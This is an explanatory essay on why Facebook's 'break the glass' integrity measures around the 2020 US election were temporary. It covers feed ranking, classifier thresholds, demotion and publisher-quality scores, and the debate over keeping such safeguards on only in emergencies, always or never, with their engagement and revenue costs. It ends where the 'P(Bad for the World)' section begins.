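# Why platforms keep integrity safeguards temporary instead of permanent

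## What temporary safeguards are, and what Facebook did in 2020

Social media companies use software to decide which posts each person sees. Most of them also try to limit the spread of posts that are false, hateful or likely to incite violence, which the industry calls "integrity" work. Some of the settings they use for this are standing safeguards, which stay on by default. Others are temporary safeguards, which a company turns on when it believes the risk is high, such as before an election or during unrest, and plans to turn off when it believes the danger has passed. Turning off a temporary safeguard is called a rollback.

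The practice became controversial because of Facebook's conduct around the US presidential election of November 3, 2020. Joe Biden won, but the sitting president, Donald Trump, claimed that the count was rigged. On January 6, 2021, a crowd of his supporters broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result. Facebook had prepared emergency interventions for the period, which its staff called "break the glass" measures, as NPR (2021) reported from internal documents that had reached Congress. The company withdrew many of them in December and restored several after the attack. Critics, some of them employees, asked why settings that Facebook thought useful in November were wrong for the rest of the year. The usual answers are that such settings reduce engagement and revenue, hold back legitimate speech, provoke political anger and rely on software that makes errors.

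### One post through the system

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Pennsylvania posts a photograph of a vote-counting hall on the evening of November 5, 2020. Her caption claims that officials inside are destroying ballots and urges people to come armed.

When one of her friends next opens Facebook, the people, pages and groups he follows have produced far more posts than he will read. Feed ranking is the automated ordering that decides which of them he sees first. In simplified form, the software estimates how likely he is to comment on each post, share it or react to it, multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

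score = (weight × chance of a comment) + (weight × chance of a share) + (weight × chance of a reaction) + …

Facebook puts the post with the highest score on top. It uses engagement, meaning what users do on the platform (visits, time spent, shares, comments, reactions), both to rank posts and to measure the company's success. An alarming claim about stolen votes draws comments and shares, so it can rank high even if nobody at Facebook wanted it there.

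Demotion lowers a post's place in the feed by multiplying its score by a fraction. If the woman's post had a score of 10 and Facebook demotes it by half, it ranks alongside posts that score 5. Friends can still find it on her profile, but fewer people scroll far enough down their feeds to see it.

Facebook cannot employ enough people to read every post and choose which to demote, so it relies on classifiers. A classifier is a model, trained on examples that people have labeled, that scores how likely a post is to belong to a category such as hate speech or incitement. The scale is large even in ordinary times. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) that Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech from July through September 2020 and found about 95 percent of them before any user complained.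 That percentage covers only the hate speech Facebook acted on, so it doesn't measure how much the company missed.

The platform sets a confidence threshold, the score above which it acts on a post. Suppose the incitement classifier scores the woman's post at 72 percent. If Facebook automatically removes only posts that score above 90 percent, hers stays up until a human reviewer gets to it. If the threshold is 70 percent, Facebook removes it at once. The lower threshold catches more incitement, but it also catches more false positives, which are legitimate posts that the classifier wrongly flags. For example, a reporter's post that quotes the woman's caption to refute it may well score almost as high as hers.

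Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to the category, and it can vary a good deal even within one company's tools. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) give figures for several classifiers built by Meta, Facebook's parent company. One identifies links to news, with its threshold set to catch 80 percent of them. Of the links it flagged in English, 90 percent were news, compared with 42 percent in Spanish.

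Many temporary safeguards are only a change to one of these numbers. The woman's post might stay up in early October and disappear in early November, though neither its wording nor the classifier had changed, because Facebook had lowered a threshold from 90 to 70.

### The measures of 2020, by type

Much of what outsiders know about the individual measures comes from a leaked 122-page draft on the role of social media, written by investigators for the House committee on the January 6 attack. The committee did not publish the draft with its final report, but the *Washington Post* released it in January 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report*). González-Bailón and colleagues later built a dated timeline from the draft, BuzzFeed's reporting and *Broken Code*, a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

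Most sources count 63 measures, though Horwitz counts 64. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) describes all 63 as changes to the news feed and notes that the public does not know the exact effects and timing of most of them. That description is loose, since several of the known measures concern groups, recommendations or comments. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the leaked draft describes 12 of the 63. Dean Jackson co-wrote the draft and now campaigns for more disclosure, so he is not neutral on whether 12 is enough, but his count fits what the others found. Meta refused to give González-Bailón and colleagues more detail, even though they were working with the company on a joint study of the election. It cited "adversarial risks" and a concern that the interventions would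 work less well in future if people knew the details, which suggests that it expected to use them again.

The known measures fall into five types.

**Demotion by classifier score.** Jackson explains that proportional demotion reduces a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the classifier's confidence. A post with a 30 percent chance of being hate speech loses 30 percent of its distribution, and the woman's post, at 72 percent for incitement, would lose nearly three quarters. Because the penalty has no single threshold, the platform can act on posts it would never be sure enough to remove, but it also imposes small penalties on many posts that break no rule. González-Bailón and colleagues date the start of the measure to October 20 for hate speech and graphic violence and October 26 for incitement. On November 5 Facebook added two blunter demotions. One applied to posts containing keywords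 associated with claims of voter fraud, and might well have demoted the woman's post a second time because of its caption. The other applied to users who in the past 30 days had posted several items that fact-checkers rated false.

**Demotion by publisher quality** penalizes an item based on who published it rather than what it contains. Facebook keeps an internal rating of news publishers, the news ecosystem quality (NEQ) score, based on signs of journalistic quality. From October 12 it demoted political videos from news pages with low scores, and from October 22 it stopped suggesting low-scoring pages for users to follow. A related measure, the "virality circuit breaker," slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites.

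A method that works through publishers can miss false posts that come from individual users. González-Bailón and colleagues identified about 114,000 posts that users had reshared at least 100 times and that fact-checkers had rated false. Individual users had started 89 percent of the resharing chains. The researchers also tried their own label, based on whether a page, group or website had a record of false posts, but it covered only about 16,000 of the 114,000. That label is not the NEQ score, but the NEQ score has the same limit. The woman's photograph carries no link and comes from no news outlet, so a rating of news outlets cannot affect it.

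Facebook restricted the distribution of live broadcasts that its systems predicted might relate to the election. Rosen reports the measure in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), the company's own defense of its record, but does not say how large the restriction was. Live video is difficult to moderate because neither a reviewer nor a classifier can check a broadcast before it happens, and viewers have already watched it by the time someone has checked it.

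**Limits on groups.** A Facebook group is a shared page where members see one another's posts, and Facebook recommends groups to users. Jackson reports that Facebook struggled to classify groups less than two weeks old, a serious weakness during a fast-moving crisis. The first "Stop the Steal" group, which claimed that Democrats were stealing the election, appeared on November 4 and had more than 360,000 members when Facebook removed it the next day. Horwitz reports that 30 percent of its members came through invitations from 0.3 percent of users.

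Several of the group measures were content-neutral, meaning that they applied regardless of what a group or post said. From October 4, Facebook stopped recommending groups created within the last 21 days. From October 15, it capped the invitations one person could send to a group at 100, down from a cap that may have been as high as 2,250. Such limits slow harmless groups as well as dangerous ones. The invitation cap was already in force when Stop the Steal grew rapidly, so it was not enough by itself to prevent that growth. Other group measures did depend on subject or conduct. Facebook stopped recommending "civic" groups, its term for groups about politics and social issues. It also froze comment threads in groups with high rates of hateful or violent comments, and required administrators of groups with a history of violations to approve each post manually.

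**Removal at lower confidence.** Facebook normally deletes a post only if it has a very high score or a person has decided to remove it. During the emergency, Rosen writes, Facebook automatically removed potentially violating content at lower confidence levels than usual, before staff had reviewed it. Horwitz reports that after November 5, it began removing posts with a 70 percent or greater chance of inciting violence. This is the harshest of the five types for a legitimate post that scores above the threshold, because users can't reach a removed post even by scrolling down.

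Rosen's 2021 account also gives the company's reason for keeping such measures temporary. Facebook feared spikes in activity that its ordinary enforcement systems could not keep up with. It introduced the measures in response to specific signals, such as a jump in the amount of content that users reported, and gradually turned some of them off as those signals returned to earlier levels. On this view, a break-glass measure substitutes for reviewers during a spike, and the reviewers can take over again when it ends. That is a coherent argument for making removal before review temporary, and probably the limits on live video too. It is much weaker for demotions based on publisher quality, because a website's poor journalistic standards don't improve when activity falls.

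### The "nicer news feed"

The argument inside Facebook came to a head over one such measure. In the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reconstructed the episode from interviews with people inside the company, several of whom spoke anonymously.

In the days after the vote, a team of employees told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that misinformation about the election was going viral on the site. Trump was already calling the election rigged, and some of the most popular news stories on Facebook came from right-wing outlets making false and misleading claims about discarded ballots, miscounted votes and skewed tallies. The employees proposed an emergency change that would give more weight to NEQ scores, which normally played a minor role in ranking the feed. Zuckerberg agreed, and the change took effect on November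 7, the day news organizations called the race for Biden.

Changing the weight of the NEQ score can change which of two stories ranks higher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a partisan story scores 9 for engagement and 2 for NEQ, and a mainstream report on the same event scores 7 and 8. If a tenth of the NEQ score is added to the engagement score, the partisan story ranks higher, by 9.2 to 7.8. If half is added, the mainstream report ranks higher, by 11 to 10. Facebook has removed neither story, and because no one has checked whether either is true, a false report from a respected outlet would rise just as an accurate one would.

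The employees told the *Times* that visibility spiked for large mainstream publishers such as CNN, NPR and the *Times*. Pages that had drawn heavy engagement with strongly partisan material, including Occupy Democrats on the left and Breitbart on the right, became less visible. Roose and colleagues give no traffic figures for these publishers, and their own newspaper was among those that gained, so the story is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, objected that the people talking to the *Times* had no decision-making authority, but he did not deny that the change had happened.

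Some employees wanted to keep the change, and at a staff meeting the week after the election they asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. It was unclear how a permanent version would affect the time people spent on Facebook. Rosen told reporters on a call later that month, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent." But John Hegeman, who ran the news feed, told the *Times* that Facebook might roll the experiments back but would study and learn from them. In December the company confirmed that it had withdrawn the change. Osborne described it to the press as a temporary step to limit the spread of inaccurate claims about the election, according to a report carried by the Deccan Herald.

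Rosen's sentence describes what Facebook had intended, but not why. It also doesn't really answer the employees, who had asked whether the company should change its plan now that they had seen the result. One possible reason to refuse is that a secret publisher rating with no appeal may be tolerable for a month but objectionable if made permanent. Facebook did not make that argument at the time.

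### The measures that stayed

Some of the emergency measures became standing safeguards. One excluded groups under 21 days old from recommendations, and Jackson knows of no later reversal. Another demoted videos from news pages with low NEQ scores, and it was still running when Meta drew up the list that it gave to the House committee. Facebook also kept civic groups out of its recommendations. On November 5, it began demoting posts that a classifier predicted to be hate speech. It made a milder version of this demotion permanent in December, raising the confidence threshold from 50 percent to 70.

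Rosen points to a change that was not one of the emergency measures. For posts about politics or social issues, Facebook began in late 2019 to phase out ranking models that boosted posts it expected people to reshare. He wrote in 2021 that those changes were still in place. The company was evidently willing to change its everyday ranking of political content.

Rosen's remark that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent" is hard to apply to the whole list. Facebook had been demoting low-NEQ videos for about a month when he spoke, and it never withdrew that measure. He may have meant only the change to news ranking, in which case the remark proved accurate.

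The measures Facebook kept may have been less disruptive than those it dropped. A new group that has to wait three weeks for recommendations can still recruit by invitation. A threshold of 70 percent excludes many of the posts that a classifier is most likely to get wrong. The extra weight for NEQ scores, by contrast, reordered news throughout the feed and visibly reduced the audiences of identifiable publishers. But the public has descriptions of only 12 of the 63 measures, and those 12 are not a random sample, so the pattern could easily change if Meta released the full list.

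The two NEQ demotions can be compared more reliably because they used the same rating of publishers. Facebook kept the demotion for videos and dropped the one for news in general. It had also given the rating a small role in ordinary ranking before the election. The company therefore had no objection in principle to ranking publishers by quality outside election periods, and its reasons for the December decision must have concerned how strongly the rating affected ranking and how much of the feed it affected.

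## Three positions: only in emergencies, always, or never

Facebook's public statements do not explain why it kept one NEQ demotion and dropped the other. People inside and outside the company have argued since 2020 about what the default should be. Some defend the practice of using blunt tools in an emergency and switching them off afterwards. Others think the useful tools should have been permanent safeguards all along. A third group thinks a company should never suppress lawful political speech, even for a few weeks. Hardly anyone applies one of these answers to every measure.

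### Only in emergencies

Guy Rosen's 2021 defense of Facebook's record contains most of this argument, and company spokespeople supplied the rest. In order, the steps are:

1. In ordinary times, reviewers, fact-checkers and classifiers with high confidence thresholds can enforce the platform's rules.
2. Around a disputed election, harmful posts can multiply faster than those systems can handle them.
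3. The tools that are fast enough for a spike act before anyone has checked a post, so they also hit posts that break no rule.
4. That harm to legitimate speech is worth accepting while dangerous posts would otherwise spread unchecked. It is not worth accepting once reviewers can keep up.
5. The company can tell which situation it is in from signals such as the number of posts that users report.
6. It should therefore switch the tools on when the signals rise and off when they fall.

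Rosen emphasized how much else Facebook was doing. By October 2021, more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security. Between March 2020 and Election Day, the company removed over 265,000 pieces of US content that broke its rules on voter interference. It expected a contested result, so it planned its election work to run through the inauguration on January 20, 2021. Rosen wrote that many of the break-glass measures stayed on until then. He called it "absurd" to blame the Capitol attack on how Facebook handled one item in a long list.

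Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, gave an example of a blunt tool in *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), an NPR story that Michigan Public carried. Facebook can reduce how often people see "deep reshares," posts that one user shares from a friend and another user then shares again. Such posts can reach people who have never heard of the author. Stone said that limiting them reduces "positive and completely benign speech" along with inflammatory speech, and that the company therefore uses the tool sparingly.

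For safeguards that rely on a classifier, some arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a demotion hits 1,000 legitimate posts a day regardless of the news. In the days after a disputed election, it also catches 500 posts a day that incite violence, so its precision is 500 out of 1,500, or 33 percent. In a quiet month, there is less incitement and it catches only 50 such posts a day. Precision drops to 50 out of 1,050, or just under 5 percent, even though the software is the same. A company could reasonably accept the first figure and reject the second. This reasoning does not apply to the limit on deep reshares, which involves no classifier. Stone's objection to that limit would be just as true in November as in June.

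Human-rights law provides a separate argument for time limits. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty binding most states, lets a government restrict expression only by law, only for certain aims such as public order or the rights of others, and only where necessary. Lawyers generally read this to include proportionality, which means the restriction must do no more damage to expression than its aim warrants and must be the mildest measure that would work.

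Platforms are not parties to the treaty, but David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, has argued that they should follow it because doing so would make moderation more transparent and more respectful of rights. The Future of Free Speech's *A framework of first reference* (2021) takes up his argument but warns that this law is difficult to apply to private companies. Amnesty International UK used much the same test after the English riots of 2011, when Prime Minister David Cameron was considering limits on social media. Its director, Kate Allen, accepted that the authorities may sometimes stop people from using social media to plan violence, but said that any limit "must be legal, proportionate and have a legitimate aim."

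A restriction that was necessary on November 5 may be unnecessary by June, so the test favors an end date, or at least a regular review. But it only partly supports what Facebook did. A restriction is still necessary if the danger persists. Proportionality depends on how harsh a measure is as well as how long it lasts, and a permanent rule that users must open a link before sharing it may well restrict speech less than one week of automatic removals. The requirement of law also means that people must be able to find out what the rule is. Facebook told its users very little about most of the 63 measures, and keeping them short doesn't fix that problem.

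### Always

Frances Haugen made the best-known case against the rollback. She had been the lead product manager on Facebook's civic misinformation team and secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before she left in May 2021. In CBS News' *Whistleblower* (2021), the *60 Minutes* interview in which she revealed her identity, she said that Facebook had turned on safety systems for the election and then, "as soon as the election was over," switched them off or restored the old settings "to prioritize growth over safety." She argued that if Facebook made its algorithm safer, people would spend less time on the site and click on fewer ads, and the company would earn less.

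Haugen's charge combines a claim about what Facebook did with a claim about why. Facebook rolled back as many as 22 measures at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet described in *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection*, an Associated Press story run by The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is about a third of the 63 measures usually counted, if the 22 are among them. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied to Haugen that the company had left "a number of the measures" on through January 6, Fortune (2021) reported. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, told the Associated Press that some ran well into February. "When those signals changed, so did the measures," Lever said. Haugen's wording is therefore too sweeping for the whole list, but in these replies Facebook didn't contradict her about a large part of it.

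The evidence about motive is weaker. At a U.S. Senate hearing two days after the broadcast, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Haugen whether Facebook had turned the safeguards off because they were costing it money. Haugen answered that the company "wanted that growth back," but cited no document (*Protecting Kids Online*, hearing transcript).

Haugen did cite documents for an earlier decision. At the time, Facebook measured engagement partly by "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. A part of its feed ranking called downstream MSI boosted posts that a user was likely to reshare and that others would then engage with. Haugen testified that in April 2020 Mark Zuckerberg received a list of "soft interventions," changes that make the platform less viral without removing content. He chose not to remove downstream MSI, even just in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had any effect on the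 overall MSI metric. This makes a growth motive in December more plausible but doesn't establish one, because the two decisions were eight months apart and concerned different settings.

It is also unclear how far Haugen blames the rollback for the riot. VOA noted that she drew no straight line between the two in the interview, while Fortune reported her as saying that the riot proved Facebook had removed the safeguards too quickly. The case for standing safeguards can do without either claim. Civil-rights advocates and former integrity staff have made much the same case on other grounds, and together with Haugen's testimony it comes to this:

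1. Feed ranking based on engagement rewards posts that provoke anger, and it does so all year.
2. The conditions that led Facebook to act in November did not end with the election.
3. Conflict builds for a long time before anyone turns to violence, so a safeguard that starts at the peak starts late.
4. Reviewers and classifiers catch only a small share of harmful posts even in ordinary times.
5. Some changes slow the spread of such posts without anyone judging what a post says, so they censor nobody.
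6. Teams that work on growth will undo those changes unless the company makes them the default.
7. The company should therefore leave them on.

Six weeks before the Capitol attack, Vanita Gupta, who then led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, told Roose and colleagues she worried that Facebook would revert all its changes even though "the conditions that brought them forward are still with us." She was right that the conflict over the election result had not ended, but her remark doesn't show that the same safeguards would have been worth having in, say, the summer of 2021.

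*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (2023), by Jonathan Stray, former Meta employee Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri, makes a more general version of her point. It draws on research into how conflicts escalate. Before the first act of violence, opposing groups come to see each other as immoral and threatening, treat each other more harshly, and lose the personal ties that might have restrained them. The paper quotes the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who observed in 1969 that a destructive conflict often continues after people have forgotten what started it. If so, a fall in user reports after the networks have called a race is poor evidence that the danger has passed.

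Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want platforms to change feed ranking to reward posts that connect opposing sides, and to limit how widely a single user can broadcast. They think moderating individual posts will only ever reach a small amount of clearly rule-breaking content, and they expect any expansion of it to bring biased enforcement and backtracking. But they make two concessions to the emergencies-only view. They accept that more aggressive moderation may be necessary when a conflict is at a violent peak. They also want platforms to stop optimizing for comments, shares or time spent "in sensitive contexts," which requires someone to decide when a context is sensitive.

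Their low opinion of moderation fits Facebook's own numbers. A 2021 internal study quoted by CBS News estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech and about 0.6 percent of violence and incitement. That is compatible with Rosen's 95 percent, which left out the posts Facebook missed. Haugen told the senators about a related failure. During the unrest of summer 2020, she said, Facebook turned off downstream MSI only for posts its software recognized as being about health or civic matters, and the software missed 80 to 90 percent of such posts. Any safeguard that relies on a classifier this poor will miss most of the posts it is meant to cover.

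For that reason she favored measures that need no classifier. Asked what she would do as chief executive, she said she would immediately restore the soft interventions of 2020, such as requiring users to click on a link before resharing it. "No one is censored by being forced to click on a link," she said. Facebook's defenders had said the safeguards affected free speech. She called this a false choice and said the real issue was how "reactive and twitchy" the platform was. Her answer works well for the link rule but doesn't cover all of Facebook's list, which included automatic removals and demotions aimed at claims of voter fraud.

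Some of her former colleagues agreed with her about deep reshares. A former employee told NPR that members of the integrity team wanted to make that limit permanent. They could point to an internal report from April 2019, when no presidential election was near, in which a Facebook data scientist estimated that such controls would cut political misinformation by 25 percent in links and by half in photos. These are one employee's estimates, and Facebook has not published the analysis behind them.

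The claim that growth teams undo safeguards comes partly from Sahar Massachi, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, an association of integrity workers. He compares a platform that has been optimized for growth for years to the top of a hill, where almost any change made for safety leads downhill, to less growth. Every other team then has an incentive to regain that growth, and may reverse the safeguard without knowing it. Haugen described the same thing at Facebook, where new growth projects regularly cancelled out changes that the integrity teams had fought for. On this account, a safeguard can be undone without anyone deciding to remove it, and one without a permanent owner is likely to weaken over time.

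The ground near the top of a smooth hill is almost flat, so mild safeguards should reduce growth only slightly. If growth falls with the square of the distance from the best setting, moving one step away loses 1 unit of growth and moving three steps loses 9. A company might then be more willing to keep a small change permanently than a large one. That would fit the measures Facebook kept, which seem to have been the less disruptive ones, though a real platform may not be anything like a smooth hill.

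Another version of the position lets users control the settings. *Break Glass* (Fiske and Mishra, 2025) proposes public classifiers that score how trustworthy or toxic posts and publishers are. Users would set their own limits, and publishers could see their scores and appeal. This would answer the complaint that a permanent rating like NEQ is secret and unaccountable. It would do less about a rumor that spreads among people who want to hear it, because they could set no limit.

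### Never

In December 2020, after the states' deadline for certifying their results, YouTube began to remove videos with false claims of widespread fraud, errors or glitches in past US presidential elections. It stopped on June 2, 2023, after tens of thousands of removals, and gave its reasons in YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023). Combined with the objections of free-speech advocates to emergency moderation, they give the following argument:

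1. A democracy needs open debate about political ideas, including controversial ideas and those that rest on false assumptions.
2. It needs that debate most during an election, which is just when companies switch temporary safeguards on.
3. A company that suppresses lawful claims because they are false makes itself a judge of political truth.
4. Removing such claims does not meaningfully reduce violence or other harm.
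5. Powers that a company takes in an emergency tend to become normal.
6. A company should therefore leave lawful political speech alone, even for a short time.

YouTube itself made the points about debate, elections and violence. Its view of elections is nearly the opposite of Rosen's. He treated an election as a reason for extra limits, while YouTube said that open debate of political ideas matters "especially in the midst of election season."

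YouTube offered no data for its claim about violence, and it admitted that the removals did curb some misinformation. It said only that the policy "could" curtail political speech without reducing harm much. It was judging old claims in what it called "today's changed landscape," two and a half years after the vote. This is little evidence on whether to remove the same claims while a crowd is organizing around them, and YouTube did not say it had been wrong to remove them in 2020.

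YouTube did not adopt the full conclusion either. It still banned lies about when, where and how to vote, false claims that could discourage people from voting, and incitement to violence. It also kept giving authoritative news sources prominence in search and recommendations. This is effectively a permanent safeguard, and it resembles the extra weight for NEQ scores that Facebook had withdrawn in December 2020. Each company could accuse the other of inconsistency. YouTube had kept a removal rule for over two years that its critics thought censorious, while its year-round ranking of publishers by authority drew little controversy.

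*How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation* (Wenn, 2023) reported that some advocates expected the decision to affect other platforms and let misinformation spread more easily. Meta did move in this direction in January 2025, when it announced the end of its US fact-checking program. Verfassungsblog's *YouTube Updates its Policy on Election Misinformation* (2023) found both upsides and downsides in the change, and objected more to relying on companies to regulate themselves in good faith.

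Concern about emergency powers becoming normal goes back to the pandemic. Until 2020, platforms had generally refused to remove posts merely for being false, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek said in an interview for the Petrie-Flom Center's *Free Speech and Regulating Online COVID Misinformation* (2020). They dropped that principle with the coronavirus. In March 2020 alone, Facebook put fact-checking warnings on 40 million posts about the pandemic. *COVID-Tech*, from the European digital-rights network EDRi, warned that automated tools, algorithms that analyze content, and state-sponsored moderation had all "become normal under COVID-19," and called this a threat to fundamental rights.

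Douek took a more mixed view. In *The Internet's Titans Make a Power Grab*, she wrote in April 2020 that users were living under an "emergency constitution" that the big platforms had invoked, yet she thought the steps against false health claims "entirely prudent." With most human moderators at home, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had to rely on automated tools, and all three acknowledged that this would lead to more mistakes. *The Internet's Titans Make a Power Grab* describes the wrongly removed posts as collateral damage, but treats the choice between blunt tools and no moderation as a simple one. Douek is therefore closer to Rosen than to EDRi on what to do in an emergency, though she worries about who declares one.

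The record since then only partly supports the warning about permanence. YouTube's removal rule outlasted the crisis behind it by more than two years, and a few of Facebook's 2020 measures became permanent. But Facebook withdrew many others within weeks, which is why its critics were angry. Massachi's argument about incentives may explain why those measures didn't last. Emergency powers tend to last when they benefit the institution that holds them, and a company that grows by spreading posts mostly doesn't benefit from limiting their spread.

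Anyone who wants a platform to do nothing has to say what doing nothing means, because feed ranking already keeps most posts from most people. The Pennsylvania woman's post about the vote count loses readers if Facebook demotes it as likely incitement, but it also loses readers if the software predicts that her friends will find it dull. A free-speech advocate can reply that only the first penalty depends on her political message. That is a fair reply when the safeguard is a keyword list or an incitement score, but it doesn't apply to content-neutral limits, such as a cap on group invitations or on deep reshares. Someone who thinks companies should never judge political speech could therefore accept several of the permanent safeguards that Haugen wants.

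### What the disagreement turns on

Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts, such as how much permanent safeguards would cost. Haugen told the senators that Facebook should accept "small tradeoffs on profit." Small tradeoffs are a weaker explanation for the rollback, but a company is unlikely to accept large ones permanently unless forced to. In an experiment on the social network Bluesky over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election, William Brady and his colleagues found that engagement-based algorithms amplified contentious posts (Northwestern University, 2026). A chronological feed and one that diversified extreme content showed people fewer of these posts and still gave them a positive experience. This only partly addresses the question of cost, because users may enjoy a feed and still spend less time on it.

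People who agree on how many legitimate posts a safeguard wrongly catches can still disagree about how much those errors matter. *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* (Berkman Klein Center, 2020) quotes Douek as saying that platforms make "consequential choices about error preference" all the time and that the pandemic only exaggerated them. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes a broader shift from treating each post as a right that trumps other interests toward proportionality and probability, meaning that a platform weighs speech against other goods and accepts that it will get some share of cases wrong. A person who thinks that wrongly silencing one voter is worse than letting ten false rumors run will reject safeguards that someone with the opposite preference would accept.

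Political exposure is harder to classify. Roose and colleagues reported that pragmatists inside Facebook feared a backlash that would lead to painful regulation. A temporary safeguard limits how long a company offends anyone, but it also tends to appear when one party's claims are spreading fastest, which makes it look aimed at that party. A standing safeguard avoids that suspicion but gives its opponents a permanent target. Nick Clegg, Meta's president for global affairs, showed how the company wanted to appear when he said in September 2022 that it would become "the greatest industrial-scale censor ever in human history" if it removed too much (TechCentral, 2022). The choice also depends on values, since one can think that a company would lose politically by keeping a safeguard and still ought to keep it.

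The dispute between Rosen and Haugen depends mostly on how much safeguards help outside crises. If nearly all of the benefit comes during crises, a permanent safeguard has drawbacks for most of the year and achieves little. If feed ranking continually shapes how people feel about their opponents, switching the safeguard off gives up most of its benefit. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, reports an experiment in *Science* in which researchers used a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds on X. Participants' political attitudes shifted by amounts comparable to several years of change in US surveys. This supports the second possibility for attitudes, but a change in attitudes may not lead to a change in violence.

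Finally, a temporary safeguard works only if the company switches it on and off at the right times. Rosen's signal for switching it off, a return of user reports to earlier levels, can mislead even if his reasoning about overloaded reviewers is right. Suppose reviewers can handle 100,000 reports a day and normally receive 80,000. If reports jump to 250,000 a day for four days, a backlog of 600,000 builds up. When reports return to normal, the reviewers can clear only 20,000 of the backlog a day, so they need another 30 days to catch up. Old posts get fewer views, so some of the backlog is less dangerous, but a company that watched only incoming reports would still switch the safeguard off a month too early. Researchers face a similar problem when they decide how long to collect data. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of platform moderation around the 2024 European elections,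 collected data for about 20 weeks after the vote, partly to allow for delayed enforcement. If no company can reliably recognize the end of a crisis, that is a reason to reject temporary safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether to leave safeguards on permanently or never use them.

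## What safer ranking costs in engagement and revenue

A company that left its safeguards on would never have to decide when a crisis had ended. Haugen thinks Facebook rejected that option because it would have slowed growth. Several safeguards did reduce how much people used Facebook or Twitter, but it is harder to show that the drop would have lasted or that it caused the rollbacks.

### From a ranking change to revenue

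Facebook and its sister platform Instagram sell their users' attention to advertisers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, reports that this business brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion in revenue in 2020 (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). People spent most of their time on Facebook in the news feed. If a demotion leads some of them to open the app less often, Facebook shows fewer advertisements and earns less.

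Suppose, with invented numbers, that a demotion reduces visits by half a percent and that revenue falls in proportion. Facebook would lose about $50 million if it kept the demotion for six weeks, and about $430 million a year if it made it permanent. Small losses also add up across measures. If Facebook had made all 63 break-glass measures permanent and each had reduced visits by a tenth of a percent, it would have lost about 6 percent of visits and more than $5 billion a year in revenue.

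A permanent safeguard also has time to change people's habits. In 2026, 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities pooled what they knew about experiments on users, and Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, wrote up the results. On social media, they report, a ranking change takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of people who visit each day. If the rest arrives along a smooth curve, then after *t* months

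share of the eventual effect = 1 − (½)^t

A two-week test would show only a little over a quarter of the eventual loss. A six-week safeguard would end after about 60 percent of the loss had occurred, while a permanent one would eventually cause all of it. The one-month figure is a rough guide because it comes from what participants said about their own platforms.

Revenue doesn't always rise with the quality of the feed. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) discusses a leaked study in which switching off the ranking algorithm gave users a worse experience but earned Facebook more money. This is one reason a company's choice of metric matters.

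Facebook measured engagement in several ways, including visits (which it called "sessions"), time spent, and a weighted count of "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report that a like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. One long, angry comment could therefore count as much as 30 likes. A safeguard that demotes posts people argue about can reduce MSI sharply even if everyone spends just as much time on the site.

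When Facebook introduced this system in January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected people to spend less time on the site, and they did. Internal memos show that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether. The new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Facebook was thus willing to give up one kind of engagement, time spent, for measures it considered more important to its future.

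Facebook was less willing to give up MSI. The April 2020 meeting that Haugen described to the Senate is recorded in a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing the changes. One proposal was to remove downstream MSI, the boost for likely reshares, from all posts. Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is the closest thing in public to a stated rule about how much engagement Facebook would give up for a safeguard, but it is one person's account of a meeting, and "material" could mean almost any amount.

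A leaked experiment plan from Facebook shows how staff would have applied such a rule. They planned to judge the same proposal, along with a demotion of deep reshares, by the effects on misinformation and inflammatory content and by "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions." Both ideas already had what the plan called "proven effects" on misinformation, so effectiveness alone would not have been enough to get either one launched.

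### "P(Bad for the World)"

The best-documented case of Facebook weakening a safeguard to protect engagement comes from a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)" (P stands for probability). Staff posted the results internally in November 2020, while the break-glass measures were still running, and Roose and colleagues saw a summary.

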